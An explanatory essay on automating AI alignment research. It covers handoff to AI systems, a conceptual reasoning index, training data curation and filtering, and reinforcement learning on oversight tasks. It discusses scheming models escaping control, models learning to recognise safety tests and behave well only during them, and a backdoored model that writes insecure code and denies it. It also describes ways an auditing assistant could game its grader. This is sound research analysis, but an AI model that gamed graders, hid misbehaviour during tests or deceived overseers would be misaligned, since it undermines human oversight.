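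The argument could fail even if every such skill were easy to train. A handoff might require an AI to learn from scarce evidence as efficiently as a top human expert. An AI with that ability could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime and might quickly become far better than people in most fields. In that case, no model would be both weak enough to be safe and good enough for the handoff. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that this kind of learning isn't necessary, but they aren't confident, and say this uncertainty makes handoff look considerably less attractive.

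One reader later condensed the argument into a diagram of a well-meaning company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company divides that time between training larger models, testing them and putting them to work, and it chooses how closely people check the AI's work. It wants to minimise the sum of two risks: that a rival causes a catastrophe, and that the company itself deploys a scheming model that escapes its control.

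In the reader's example, the rival is three months from runaway AI progress, while the research needed to deal with the danger would take people 25 to 125 years, so the company needs to speed up research by a factor of 100 to 500. AI systems might manage 500 or more, because they would think 50 times faster than people, and going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 copies would add a further factor of 10 to 20. If people had to understand and check everything, the reader thinks the speedup might be only about 10. That difference is the reason to hand the research over to AI systems instead of supervising them. But the reader admits that the 100 to 500 figure is an assumption, and that supervision might be enough if the company needed only a factor of 10.

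The diagram also shows that the benefits depend on what the company does. Better conceptual reasoning lowers the risk from a rival if nothing else changes, because the AI does more useful work. It lowers the risk of scheming only if the company therefore stops at a smaller model. A company that keeps training until a fixed date ends up with the same large model, except that it is somewhat better at planning deception. If a company never hands over, human checking remains the bottleneck, so the extra skill adds little benefit and some danger.

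Commenters disagreed about timing. One thought developers should improve conceptual reasoning soon, while models still reason in text that people can read. Another said that better conceptual reasoning might turn a model into a schemer if its goals already conflict with people's but it is too incoherent or short-sighted to have noticed. It is also unclear whether scheming becomes more common as models grow. One reader pointed out that larger models may learn from fewer training tasks, which people could then design and grade more carefully. If so, there is less reason to hand over to weaker models.

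### Measuring a skill that has no answer key

A team now at Redwood Research is trying to improve AI models' conceptual reasoning directly. The project grew out of research on acausal cooperation, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate with or affect one another but can reason about one another's choices. According to Nguyen, a team member, much of this research is conceptual, and the team wanted AI assistants that could help with it as early as possible. The team also believed that conceptual research was more useful for many kinds of safety work than for capabilities research. Its immediate goal was a model that writes good critiques of arguments, and it thought it was close to having one that could write high-quality comments for LessWrong, a discussion forum.

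When a question has no known answer to grade against, people can rate arguments instead of conclusions. For example, nobody can settle whether utilitarianism is the right theory of ethics, but people can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is nearly irrelevant to someone who proposed the theory only for finite cases. For their 2025 dataset, Cooper and colleagues collected short texts that take a position, along with critiques of them, and rated each critique on qualities such as whether its claims are correct and whether it attacks something central to the position.

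In one example, the position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since some of the beliefs it calls true are about what people ought to do. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight. Mistakes of this kind don't produce error messages, so an assistant that makes them can badly mislead an alignment researcher.

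In August 2026 the team and Anthropic published an index of such abilities. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) explains that 60% of the score comes from a larger version of the argument dataset. Another 20% measures consistency, for instance whether a model ever considers two things together more probable than one of them alone. The final 20% comes from multiple-choice questions in decision theory, many of them about dealing with copies of oneself. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on the argument test is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree somewhat among themselves, even an ideal model would probably reach only about 85 on this test, which puts the ceiling for the whole index at about 91. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

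The index measures how well a model judges arguments but not how well it invents them, which is at least as important in research. It also depends heavily on the judgement of Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Other experts independently rated some of them and agreed with one another much more than models agreed with people. Still, a developer who trained a model to score well would partly be teaching it Cooper's taste. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest a harder test, in which a model tries to reproduce or improve on organisations' unpublished conceptual research, which it cannot have read. This would be closer to actual research, but the supply of unpublished work is limited.

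### Do both fields share the same bottlenecks?

A critic of these plans replied in 2026 that most of the weaknesses AI systems have in alignment research also limit them in capabilities research. According to the critic, the systems weigh evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual problems and become unreliable when there is no right answer to learn from. Progress on any of these weaknesses would, the critic argued, speed up AI research in general. The critic accepts that alignment research seems to need more conceptual breakthroughs than capabilities research does, and that philosophy is probably less useful for automating capabilities research.

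Greenblatt and Stastny don't deny the overlap. They say some general acceleration may be unavoidable, and their suggestions for training include forecasting, decisions in games where a player doesn't know which model of the game is right, and some kinds of research taste (the ability to judge what is worth trying). Companies want research taste for capabilities work at least as much as alignment researchers want it. The disagreement is therefore about how large the overlap is. The example with doubled conceptual speed showed that a shared skill can raise D and C together, so the critic can be right about the bottleneck even if D goes up.

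Measurements suggest that the skills are related but not identical. In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues found that models' rankings at judging arguments broadly followed their general ability, as the critic would expect. Newer models usually beat older ones from the same company, and larger ones usually beat smaller ones. But a year later, according to Cooper and colleagues, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each led their company's other models on many outside benchmarks but were not its best on the conceptual index. The comparison for Fable 5 is somewhat unclear, because Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused.

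The critic's next objection is that training for a narrow skill tends to have broader effects. Training models on logic problems has improved their results on unrelated mathematics. Telling models to think step by step began as a simple way to get more careful answers, and it helped lead to today's reasoning models, which think for much longer before they answer. So even if someone found a technique that improved only philosophy, other people might use it for something else. The critic would reconsider if anyone could point to a narrow skill that researchers had advanced without discovering a more general method.

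Some evidence suggests that transfer between skills has limits. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, with and without extended reasoning. By their main measure, the reasoning version judged arguments better in six pairs, worse in three, and equally well in one, but most differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Their best guess is that companies had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that what the models learned didn't carry over to conceptual questions.

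This supports Greenblatt and Stastny's belief that ordinary training may neglect conceptual skill. It doesn't address the critic's worry about transfer in the other direction. A model that learned to notice hidden assumptions in arguments might also notice them in the design of a pretraining experiment. Finding out how much carries over would require experiments that train models on safety tasks and then measure their performance on both alignment and capabilities research.

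### Time and trust

Some safety work takes calendar time, however good the assistant is. The critic's examples include campaigning for a pause, raising money for a promising new method and developing technology to verify how countries use their computing power. Faster AI progress leaves less time for this work. This is the critic's strongest point, because a higher D doesn't remove that harm.

Suppose a dangerous capability is eight years of unassisted research away, and S and C are both 2. The capability will arrive in four years, and alignment researchers will do eight years' worth of work before then. If training raises S to 4 and C to 2.5, they will do 12.8 years' worth, a large improvement. But the capability will arrive in 3.2 years, so anyone negotiating a treaty will have almost ten months less to do it.

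Some research may also take a minimum amount of time, however many people work on it. In one model of the problem, aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years. Many people working in parallel can do 900 of these, but the other 100 consist of four lines of thought that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the last. Hiring more researchers cannot bring the total below 25 years, but an AI that thought 50 times as fast as a person could finish such a line of thought in six months if it were good enough at conceptual reasoning. In this case, the time objection gives some support to the other side.

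Greenblatt and Stastny hope that AI systems will gain time after a handoff through political work, such as helping countries coordinate, advising on policy and spreading better safety methods to rivals. The critic doubts that skill at persuasion would help people who want a pause, because AI companies will have the best models and the most computing power to argue for what they want. Neither side has much evidence. But faster progress takes away time immediately, while any time AI might gain later is uncertain, so it seems right to count the lost time in full and discount the possible gain.

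The critic also thinks that models may become skilled enough to take over alignment research before people can trust them to do it honestly. Models still flatter users, deceive them and behave in ways their developers never intended, while their research skill may improve anyway as they become more capable. The critic therefore prefers direct work on alignment, such as making models less likely to recognise safety tests, which has little obvious use in capabilities research.

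The trend in the index gives this some support. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the argument test will begin to reach its ceiling around August 2027. Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. If models are getting better at judging arguments this quickly anyway, a special effort might bring the skill forward by only a few months. That could still matter to a developer whose lead is only a few months. The trend isn't evidence, though, that models will soon be able to produce original conceptual research.

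Greenblatt and Stastny largely set scheming aside in their essay and assume that developers deal with it separately. They agree that ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in becoming highly confident that a handoff will go well. But on the path they expect by default, they think somewhat more of the risk comes from models that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from scheming, provided that developers hand over at a lower level of capability. So the critic is right that skill isn't enough, but a sincere model with poor judgement could also ruin a handoff.

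It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks skill or trustworthiness. If it praises a bad argument, it may have missed the flaw, or it may have seen the flaw and said what the user wanted to hear. This makes calibrated honesty a particularly good target, because it improves the work and gives people better grounds for relying on it. But Greenblatt and Stastny point out that a company might have a reason to train such candour away, since a model with sound judgement might tell the company's own staff that the company is being reckless.

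### Can the research be easy without helping capabilities?

Finally, the critic accuses supporters of inconsistency. Supporters tend to think these skills are fairly easy to improve because companies neglect them. But when somebody worries about the effect on capabilities, supporters may answer that companies have already spent billions on AI agents and found all the easy improvements. If the skills overlap with those of capabilities research, easy improvements in conceptual reasoning are also easy improvements in capabilities, and companies evidently haven't found them all.

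Greenblatt and Stastny can avoid the contradiction because they don't claim that companies have found everything. They think commercial pressure will solve a reasonable fraction of the problem but not all of it, because some valuable abilities are hard to measure or take too long to get feedback on. For example, a company can compare how well two models program over a week far more easily than how well they handle strategy over a decade.

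Training an ability that companies neglect is fairly safe if they have little use for it, but if they neglect it because they can't measure it, anyone who builds a good measure removes that obstacle for them too. Companies probably neglect philosophy mostly for the first reason and conceptual reasoning mostly for the second. Redwood Research keeps its argument dataset private and gives access on request, but anyone can read the scores, and Anthropic helped create the index. A developer with a large lead might use such a measure to reach a safer handoff with a smaller model, while a rival could use it to train a better judge of which capabilities experiments to run.

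The critic argues that pursuing this research is an unnecessary risk when other safety work looks equally promising, but doesn't claim to know that it does more harm than good. The critic asks people who do pursue it to invite criticism of their plans, in public where that is safe, and to decide in advance what they will do if they discover something dangerous.

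## Can curated training data make a model better at alignment research?

Curated data can probably make a model better at some alignment research, but there is little direct evidence. In the closest test, one model got better at one task, planning experiments, as judged by another model. Nobody seems to have published a study that trained a model on a large body of alignment research and then measured its skill at both alignment and capabilities work. There is much better evidence for the opposite method, keeping a model ignorant of a dangerous subject. But that evidence comes mostly from biology, and machine learning is much harder to separate from the other things an alignment researcher needs a model to know.

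### What the data could teach

| Kind of data | What a model could learn from it | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and forum posts | Facts, terms, known results and arguments | Pretraining, or as documents supplied with a request |
| Records of research in progress | What researchers try, in what order, and when they give up | Late pretraining or fine-tuning |
| Expert corrections of a model's drafts | Which of its own mistakes matter | Fine-tuning |
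| Worked critiques | How to find the flaw in a plan or argument | Fine-tuning, including that of a grader |
| Synthetic examples | The same facts in many forms, or practice at rare tasks | Late pretraining or fine-tuning |

Papers are the easiest of these to collect, but they leave out most of the work. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's 2022 plan, proposes that alignment researchers record the rest. A model could train on a document's edit history by predicting what the author will delete or add next. Recordings of meetings would capture questions and explanations that are never published. Screen recordings would show how people use their tools, and spoken commentary would explain why. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had filmed himself working on a toy problem, estimated that narrating normal work would make it take 10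 to 20% longer.

The essay argues in part that collecting records of alignment research to train AI would give the field an advantage, because no other field seemed to be doing this. That argument is weaker now, because the logs of companies' AI agents presumably document capabilities research in more detail than volunteers could. Alignment research produces such logs too. For example, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that developed and tested their own alignment ideas and shared their findings on a forum.

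Recording people creates risks that logging agents mostly avoids. A leak could expose private conversations or unpublished results that would help capabilities research, and users might get a public model to repeat them. The essay therefore recommends making participation voluntary and letting researchers decide who may use their data.

### The problem of scale

Alignment research is a tiny part of a model's pretraining data. If a collection of alignment research contains 100 million tokens (a token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word on average) and the pretraining corpus contains 10 trillion, the collection makes up 0.001% of the corpus. Recording researchers' conversations would help only a little. If researchers recorded 500 two-hour conversations every week, at 150 words a minute, they would collect about 600 million tokens a year, or 0.006% of the corpus.

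Training on the collection ten times could raise its share to 0.01%, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) notes that repetition brings diminishing returns. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that continuing to pretrain a model directly on a small specialist corpus was ineffective. Its remedy was to expand the corpus into a much larger synthetic one first, and *SPA* (2026) takes the same approach. Both methods aim to make a model remember the documents' contents, which is useful, but an alignment researcher can often get the same benefit by giving the model the document.

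Alignment text can make up a larger share of the data in late-stage training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens that gave extra weight to high-quality and specialised text. In a final stage of that size, 100 million tokens of alignment text would make up 0.2%, and five passes would bring the share to 1%. But alignment text displaces other text and the model may get worse at other things, so developers usually mix in ordinary data.

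Another way to raise the share is to discard unrelated text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that choosing documents to match the target helps, but that the best filter becomes less strict as models grow. Keeping only the best-matching 3% worked best at small computing budgets, while lighter filtering worked better at larger ones. Mohri finds that with enough computing power and a limited pool of text, it is best not to filter at all. A leading developer should therefore add alignment data without discarding the rest. The assistant would keep its skill at capabilities work, so D could rise only through S.

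Developers can't easily find the right mixture of training data by trial and error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback. Synthetic text can also have unexpected effects. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make models worse at risky biology by training them on deliberately false documents about it, but the models' test scores often went up. They suspect the documents taught the models enough about the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

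### What people have built and tested

So far, collections of alignment text have mainly been used to build tools for finding and explaining existing work. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues gathered about 89 million tokens of text, including some from outside the field for comparison. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and built prototypes for search and summaries. Volunteers at StampyAI maintain a successor to the dataset. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer database, and its creator was using the same dataset as a starting point for adding forum posts.

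One chatbot built on such a collection retrieves relevant passages and gives them to a general model along with the user's question. A retrieved paper can influence the answer however small its share of the pretraining data was, but retrieval doesn't teach the model judgement. When the chatbot still ran on GPT-3.5, one of its developers expected it to be useful mostly for helping people access existing knowledge. An alignment researcher who was sceptical of such tools thought they might double productivity, or at best raise it five- to tenfold, because people would still do most of the important thinking.

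*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) came closest to testing whether expert data can teach a model alignment research. Ye and Benton collected about 360 project proposals from two training programmes for alignment researchers and kept 60 for testing. For each proposal, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5, standing in for a human expert, critiqued and scored each plan. Reinforcement learning directly on these scores raised Haiku's score by 18 points but required on the order of 100,000 graded plans.

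Ye and Benton then trained a second copy of Haiku on the expert's critiques to grade the plans. They updated this grader as the plans improved, and got the full gain with a tenth as many expert judgements. Giving the grader guidelines in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it recovered only about 35% of the gain. In their other experiment, on short stories, graders that learned only from the expert's scores were much easier to fool, which suggests that the written reasons are worth collecting.

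At half an hour each, ten thousand critiques would still take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one expert's working time. A company could afford this, though the experts would have to give up some of their own research. It is also unclear how much the 18 points matter, because a plan that Opus 4.5 rates highly may not lead to a good experiment. The experiments don't measure spillover, since the only other task was writing stories.

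Two other lines of research are less similar to the proposal than they sound. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) concerns late-stage training meant to make a model behave well, which doesn't necessarily make it better at research. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) does aim to improve research skill, by training a model to analyse a set of related papers, find a problem they leave open, and write a plan for solving it. But the method would presumably work just as well with papers on efficient pretraining, and a model trained on alignment papers might become better at planning capabilities research too.

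General progress in AI models may also have made curated data less necessary. Chen and colleagues' successful agents ran on a general-purpose model. To be useful, curated data would have to add something such models don't already learn, most likely on conceptual questions.

### Demski's proposals

In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski wanted experts to spend a lot of time correcting models. Demski thinks of a language model as a very good guess about what people might write. When the model invents a plausible reference on an obscure topic, it is filling in a detail it never learned, and the remedy is to give it the correct detail in a way that lasts. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries far too little information to teach the model that detail.

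The essay sketches a tool for giving better feedback. A researcher highlights a faulty passage in the model's answer and either picks a suggested correction or writes one. The model then proposes amendments to its constitution, the written principles that guide its training, so that it catches similar mistakes in future. It also generates examples of how an amendment would change its other answers, and the researcher revises the amendment until the examples look right.

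The preview matters because a small update can have wide effects. Demski believed that Anthropic had merely taught Claude some facts about how it was made, including Constitutional AI, the company's method of training with written principles. Yet Claude kept promoting Constitutional AI as the solution to whatever alignment problem Demski raised, and it defended the kind of empirical research Anthropic does against more theoretical work. This is one person's experience with old models, but it points to a real risk that a model trained mostly on one company's alignment papers will learn that company's opinions along with its methods.

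Demski also argued against full autonomy, comparing assistants at the time to a nervous intern who runs off to write a report before anyone has finished explaining the job. When Demski's brother told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, it gave him generic advice when it should have asked what kind of game he had in mind. Demski thought companies favoured autonomy partly because it is easier to train, since finished work is easier to collect than records of collaboration. Demski also thought autonomy was easier to imagine and appealed to the people who control budgets.

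The choice of training data matters because a model trained on finished papers learns to produce text that looks like a finished paper, while recorded conversations could teach it when to ask a question or challenge an assumption. The essay's main proposal was to pair safety researchers with engineers, which Demski hoped might produce an assistant that many safety researchers share and maintain like a wiki. Demski also wanted to keep people involved because of a broader hope that AI would increase people's power to act for themselves.

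Agents have since become far more useful for tasks that a program can score than Demski's argument suggests. The argument is stronger for conceptual work, where nothing stops an agent from spending a week on a bad assumption.

One commenter asked whether people who plan data centres or study reinforcement learning would want a good collaborator too. Demski replied that feedback from safety researchers would improve the model at safety research in particular, and that the project would keep checking this. But Demski conceded that the feedback tools could serve any field, and that teaching models to use proof-checking software, another of the essay's ideas, looked more like a general capability. Whether this kind of training helps alignment research more than capabilities research therefore depends on how much it also improves models at other work, which nobody has measured.

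### Convincing but wrong

In 2025 Demski returned to the subject in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, where "slop" means AI output that looks right at first glance but isn't. When Demski asked for a proof, models would assume the conclusion in one of the steps without saying so, and the error took longer to find with each new model. Those models are long out of date, and software can now check formal proofs, but not most arguments about alignment. Demski worries, following the alignment researcher John Wentworth, that a company will ask an early powerful AI how to align a superintelligence, receive a convincing wrong answer, and act on it.

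Demski wants models to be more coherent, which means they should apply what they know, including their values, in every context and know the limits of their knowledge. They should also prefer a valid step to one that reaches the desired conclusion. Useful training data might include abandoned proofs and investigations that end in "I don't know", which researchers rarely publish. Demski's own suggestion is to borrow from logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to reason under uncertainty about unproved claims. Some of Demski's acquaintances think this is dangerous because it could speed up capabilities research. Demski argues that safety and capabilities researchers share an interest in reducing slop.

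A critic replied that an AI that produces slop doesn't work very well, so its ideas for improving itself should be slop too. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether such an idea helps in the short term and discard it if it doesn't. The dangerous ideas are those that appear to work but cause trouble later. This refinement explains how the same model could be good at capabilities research and bad at the parts of alignment research that concern long-term effects.

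The critic's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a project gains nothing if it speeds up helpful and dangerous abilities equally. The critic added that alignment researchers who just want a better assistant could wait six months for one. Demski's plan therefore needs methods that advance helpful abilities more than dangerous ones. Demski also acknowledged that the plan depends on companies caring when their own AI says it doesn't know whether going ahead is safe.

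### Removing knowledge

A developer could also try to lower C by keeping knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged. In the strict version, the researchers removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

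The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) from scratch. On a test of risky biology designed to stop models from comparing the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of risky biology. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps.

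If 300 million tokens can't easily teach a model a subject it missed in pretraining, fine-tuning on a smaller collection of alignment data may not add much new knowledge either. But leading models are much larger and have presumably already been trained on a lot of alignment research, so fine-tuning might still bring out skills they don't normally use.

Filtering failed when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, which the filtered models could use about as well as the unfiltered one. An agent with a search engine could therefore make up for much of its missing knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a more precise method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It worked better on larger models, though the largest tested had only about 7 billion parameters. The method still removes text related to a dangerous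 subject, which isn't quite the same as text that teaches a dangerous skill.

Other researchers want to make some abilities available only to people with permission. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to each layer of a network for each restricted subject. For example, text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network. The developer can then turn that module off for most users, so a single training run replaces several separately filtered models.

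Roland and colleagues first tested this on children's stories, with four topics restricted. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict equally well, so 1 means no loss. With a topic's module on, the score for that topic averaged 0.95, compared with 0.96 for filtered models. With the module off, the score for one typical topic was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a filtered model. The method also worked on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, and the separation grew stronger with model size, up to 5 billion parameters.

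In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) tried to add permissions to existing 1.7-billion-parameter models by limiting how much of certain parts of the network each user's requests could use. Restrictions that seemed harmless on their own could damage useful abilities when combined. On new questions, the restrictions suppressed dangerous knowledge at most half as well as they had on the questions used to design them, and for cybersecurity the effect reversed. Anyone able to retrain the model could also remove the restrictions.

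### Could this work for machine learning?

Filtering all machine learning content out of the training data would ruin an alignment assistant. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, is safety research that required pretraining several models from scratch. An assistant that knew nothing about pretraining could hardly have helped with that work.

Filtering also seems poorly suited to removing capabilities research skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise facts that come from a small subset of documents. Skill at improving a pretraining pipeline draws on programming, mathematics and statistics, which appear throughout the training data and which alignment researchers also need. A capabilities researcher could also give the assistant any paper that had been filtered out.

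A narrower target might work better. Roland and colleagues chose Lisp to stand in for a rare or private body of code. A developer might similarly put its own training code and unpublished efficiency tricks in a module, which would help protect them from outsiders. This would do less to limit the developer's own capabilities research, because the company would surely turn the module on for the staff who do it. Access would also be granted by person rather than by purpose, so an alignment researcher who had it could use the module for either kind of work.

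Even a narrow restriction raises D only if it slows alignment research proportionally less than capabilities research. In the earlier example, S is 1.6, C is 2.5 and D is 0.64. If the restriction lowers C to 2 and S to 1.5, D rises to 0.75. If S falls to 1.3 instead, D barely changes, and both kinds of research are slower.

### Do alignment texts teach models how to pass tests?

Alignment papers describe how researchers monitor models, set traps for them and look for signs of deception. A model trained on these papers might learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. It might also learn to imitate the misbehaviour they describe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that training texts about AI can be self-fulfilling, making models more or less aligned depending on how the texts discuss AI.

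The same study shows that safety tests can closely resemble published writing about safety. Its researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 2,671 questions based on more than 130 articles and transcripts, many from the blogs of Anthropic and Redwood Research. Each question describes a high-stakes situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. Training a model on those blogs would expose it to much of the source material for the questions.

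One reply is that most of this text is already public, so leading models will probably be trained on it anyway unless developers filter it out. But this only partly answers the objection, because a curated collection would make the text much more prominent in training. A colleague of Demski's took the worry further, arguing that future AIs will read everything safety researchers publish, so publishing almost anything could do more harm than good.

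Demski disagreed, arguing that AI is already helping to build its successors and that information should be judged by whether it makes a disastrous mistake along the way more or less likely. Demski compared this to crossing unknown country with a large group that one can't leave. Most information about the route is worth sharing, though perhaps not the way to the nearest cliff if most of the group wants to jump. By this standard, a developer should train the model on papers about finding flaws in arguments, but not on the exact questions of a test it plans to use.

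Removing every account of misbehaviour could backfire. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to understand bad behaviour to resist it. One of the researchers behind *Alignment Pretraining* later wrote that adding texts about well-behaved AI didn't stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky advice.

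A more promising answer is to keep descriptions of tests out of the training data and supply them only when an alignment researcher needs them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach for dual-use knowledge in general, using databases that a model can open only for trusted users. A model trained on filtered data can still use a document it is given, which is a weakness when the aim is to keep it from helping with weapons but an advantage here. The assistant could read about an audit while helping to design one, and the developer could test the same model without those documents. This would fail if the model could search the web during the test.

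## Can reinforcement learning on safety tasks improve safety work alone?

Reinforcement learning on safety tasks probably can't improve safety work alone. It can make an assistant better at the parts of alignment research that a grader can score reliably, but those parts have the most in common with capabilities research, so much of the gain would probably carry over. On work that graders cannot score reliably, the same training may teach a model to produce whatever gets a high score.

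### One round of training

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that can find hidden behaviour in other models. An engineer fine-tunes a copy of an existing model to write insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain bank, and to deny this if asked. The engineer records this behaviour as the answer key.

The assistant then gets the altered copy, some tools and a time limit. It might question the copy about its goals, or give it pairs of requests that differ only in the client's name and compare the resulting code. It submits a report, and the grader, probably another language model, compares the report with the engineer's note. The report gets 1 point if it names the planted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

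In a common form of reinforcement learning, the assistant attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each score with the average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The program then adjusts the assistant, but not the altered copy, to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. If comparing paired requests tends to lead to success, the assistant will be more likely to do it on the next task.

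Training needs many such copies. The 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues built are enough for a test, but an assistant that trained on them for long could memorise the answers. Language models can invent new behaviours and write the training examples that plant them, so a developer could make thousands of copies. Some copies should have nothing planted in them, or the assistant will learn to assume that every model has a planted behaviour.

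The assistant can also gain points without doing the work. If the engineer always picks from the same ten kinds of behaviour, the assistant can score by accusing the copy of all ten, unless the grader deducts points for false accusations. A carelessly named file might reveal the answer. The assistant might learn to recognise the traces that fine-tuning leaves, a skill that would be useless on a model whose bad behaviour arose by accident. It might also learn a confident style that the grader mistakes for a correct answer.

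Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, plans to train an assistant partly in this way. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a model that would first learn from a large collection of experiments on one "subject model". It would then do reinforcement learning on many oversight tasks with verified answers, and finally learn to answer questions in plain language, such as whether the subject has an objective that it wouldn't admit to.

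### How well can a grader score alignment work?

| Work | How a grader can score it | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding planted behaviours | Compare the report with the answer key | Accidental misbehaviour may look different |
| Training a strong model from a weak model's labels | Test the strong model on correct labels that researchers hold back | Methods may fail on questions that people can't label |
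| Building detectors of deception | Count hits and false alarms on labelled examples | The examples may be unlike real deception |
| Designing experiments | Have an expert or a model rate the plan, or run it | A convincing plan may teach researchers nothing |
| Conceptual work | Have experts rate the arguments | The experts may share the same mistake |

The first three kinds of work are checkable tasks. Experiment design is only partly checkable, because the best way to score a plan is to carry it out. When Ye and Benton trained a model directly on ratings of its plans, they needed on the order of 100,000 ratings. If each rating required an experiment that occupied one processor for a day, the experiments would take about 274 processor-years, and someone would still have to judge the value of the results.

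In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though few people could define exactly what a bus looks like. Others are hard to supervise because people make systematic errors when judging them. The researchers think alignment research contains many of these harder tasks, including the final judgement on whether a new model is safe.

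One example is a set of ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If each paper's method would miss a scheming model half the time, and the methods fail independently, all ten will miss it only about once in a thousand times. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being wrong in a way that defeats every method, they will all miss it at least 20% of the time. The overall conclusion could then be far too confident even if every paper is right about its own results. Shared assumptions like this are harder to find when an AI system writes hundreds of papers, especially if copies of one model wrote them all.

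Checkable work also contains conceptual problems. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research suspected that some well-regarded experiments don't measure what their designers think they do, and said that only conceptual work could establish which ones. If so, developers can't rely on empirical feedback to produce even a good experimenter, though they might get lucky.

### A proposal to train for truth-seeking

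Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) proposes grading how a model reaches its conclusions, so that people can train it to do research they can't judge. Graders would check whether the model changes its mind appropriately when it sees new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, because on a question like whether to ban guns they might reward agreement with their own views.

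Clymer would train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them advise the developer. To answer a question such as whether to release a model, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate the findings and give a combined answer. That answer would only need to be better than the one people would have reached.

To test the training, developers could withhold all data from after 2020 and see whether the agents make superhuman forecasts or discover the main results of later alignment research. This is the best part of the proposal, because developers could check the agents' answers against what has happened since 2020 rather than rely on graders' opinions. The test would be expensive, since it requires a capable model that has never seen the later data. It also covers only discoveries that people were able to make and recognise.

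Clymer says the method fails if the agents start out badly misaligned. They must be at least as earnest as ordinary human researchers and must stay that way as the work gets harder, perhaps by monitoring one another. The main job left for human researchers would then be to rule out bad misalignment in agents about as capable as people.

Several critics doubted that grading the process avoids the problem. A model can learn to appear to weigh evidence carefully without doing so, and telling the difference takes time and expertise. One critic had found it quicker to write unusual algorithms from scratch than to find the mistakes in a model's plausible attempts. Clymer replied that the training would teach models to look for such mistakes themselves. But the training could teach this only for the kinds of mistakes that graders notice.

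Another critic asked what would have happened if an organisation had tried this in 2020 while wrongly believing, partly through social conformity, that powerful AI was 30 years away. Suppose that whenever the organisation held an essay contest to find its own errors, its judges gave the prize to someone who argued that the danger was even smaller than the organisation thought. Nobody in the discussion explained how training on those judges' decisions would produce a model that told the organisation it was wrong. Clymer's choice of neutral questions, such as those about student loans, helps only if the model's honesty on them carries over to questions on which the judges have opinions.

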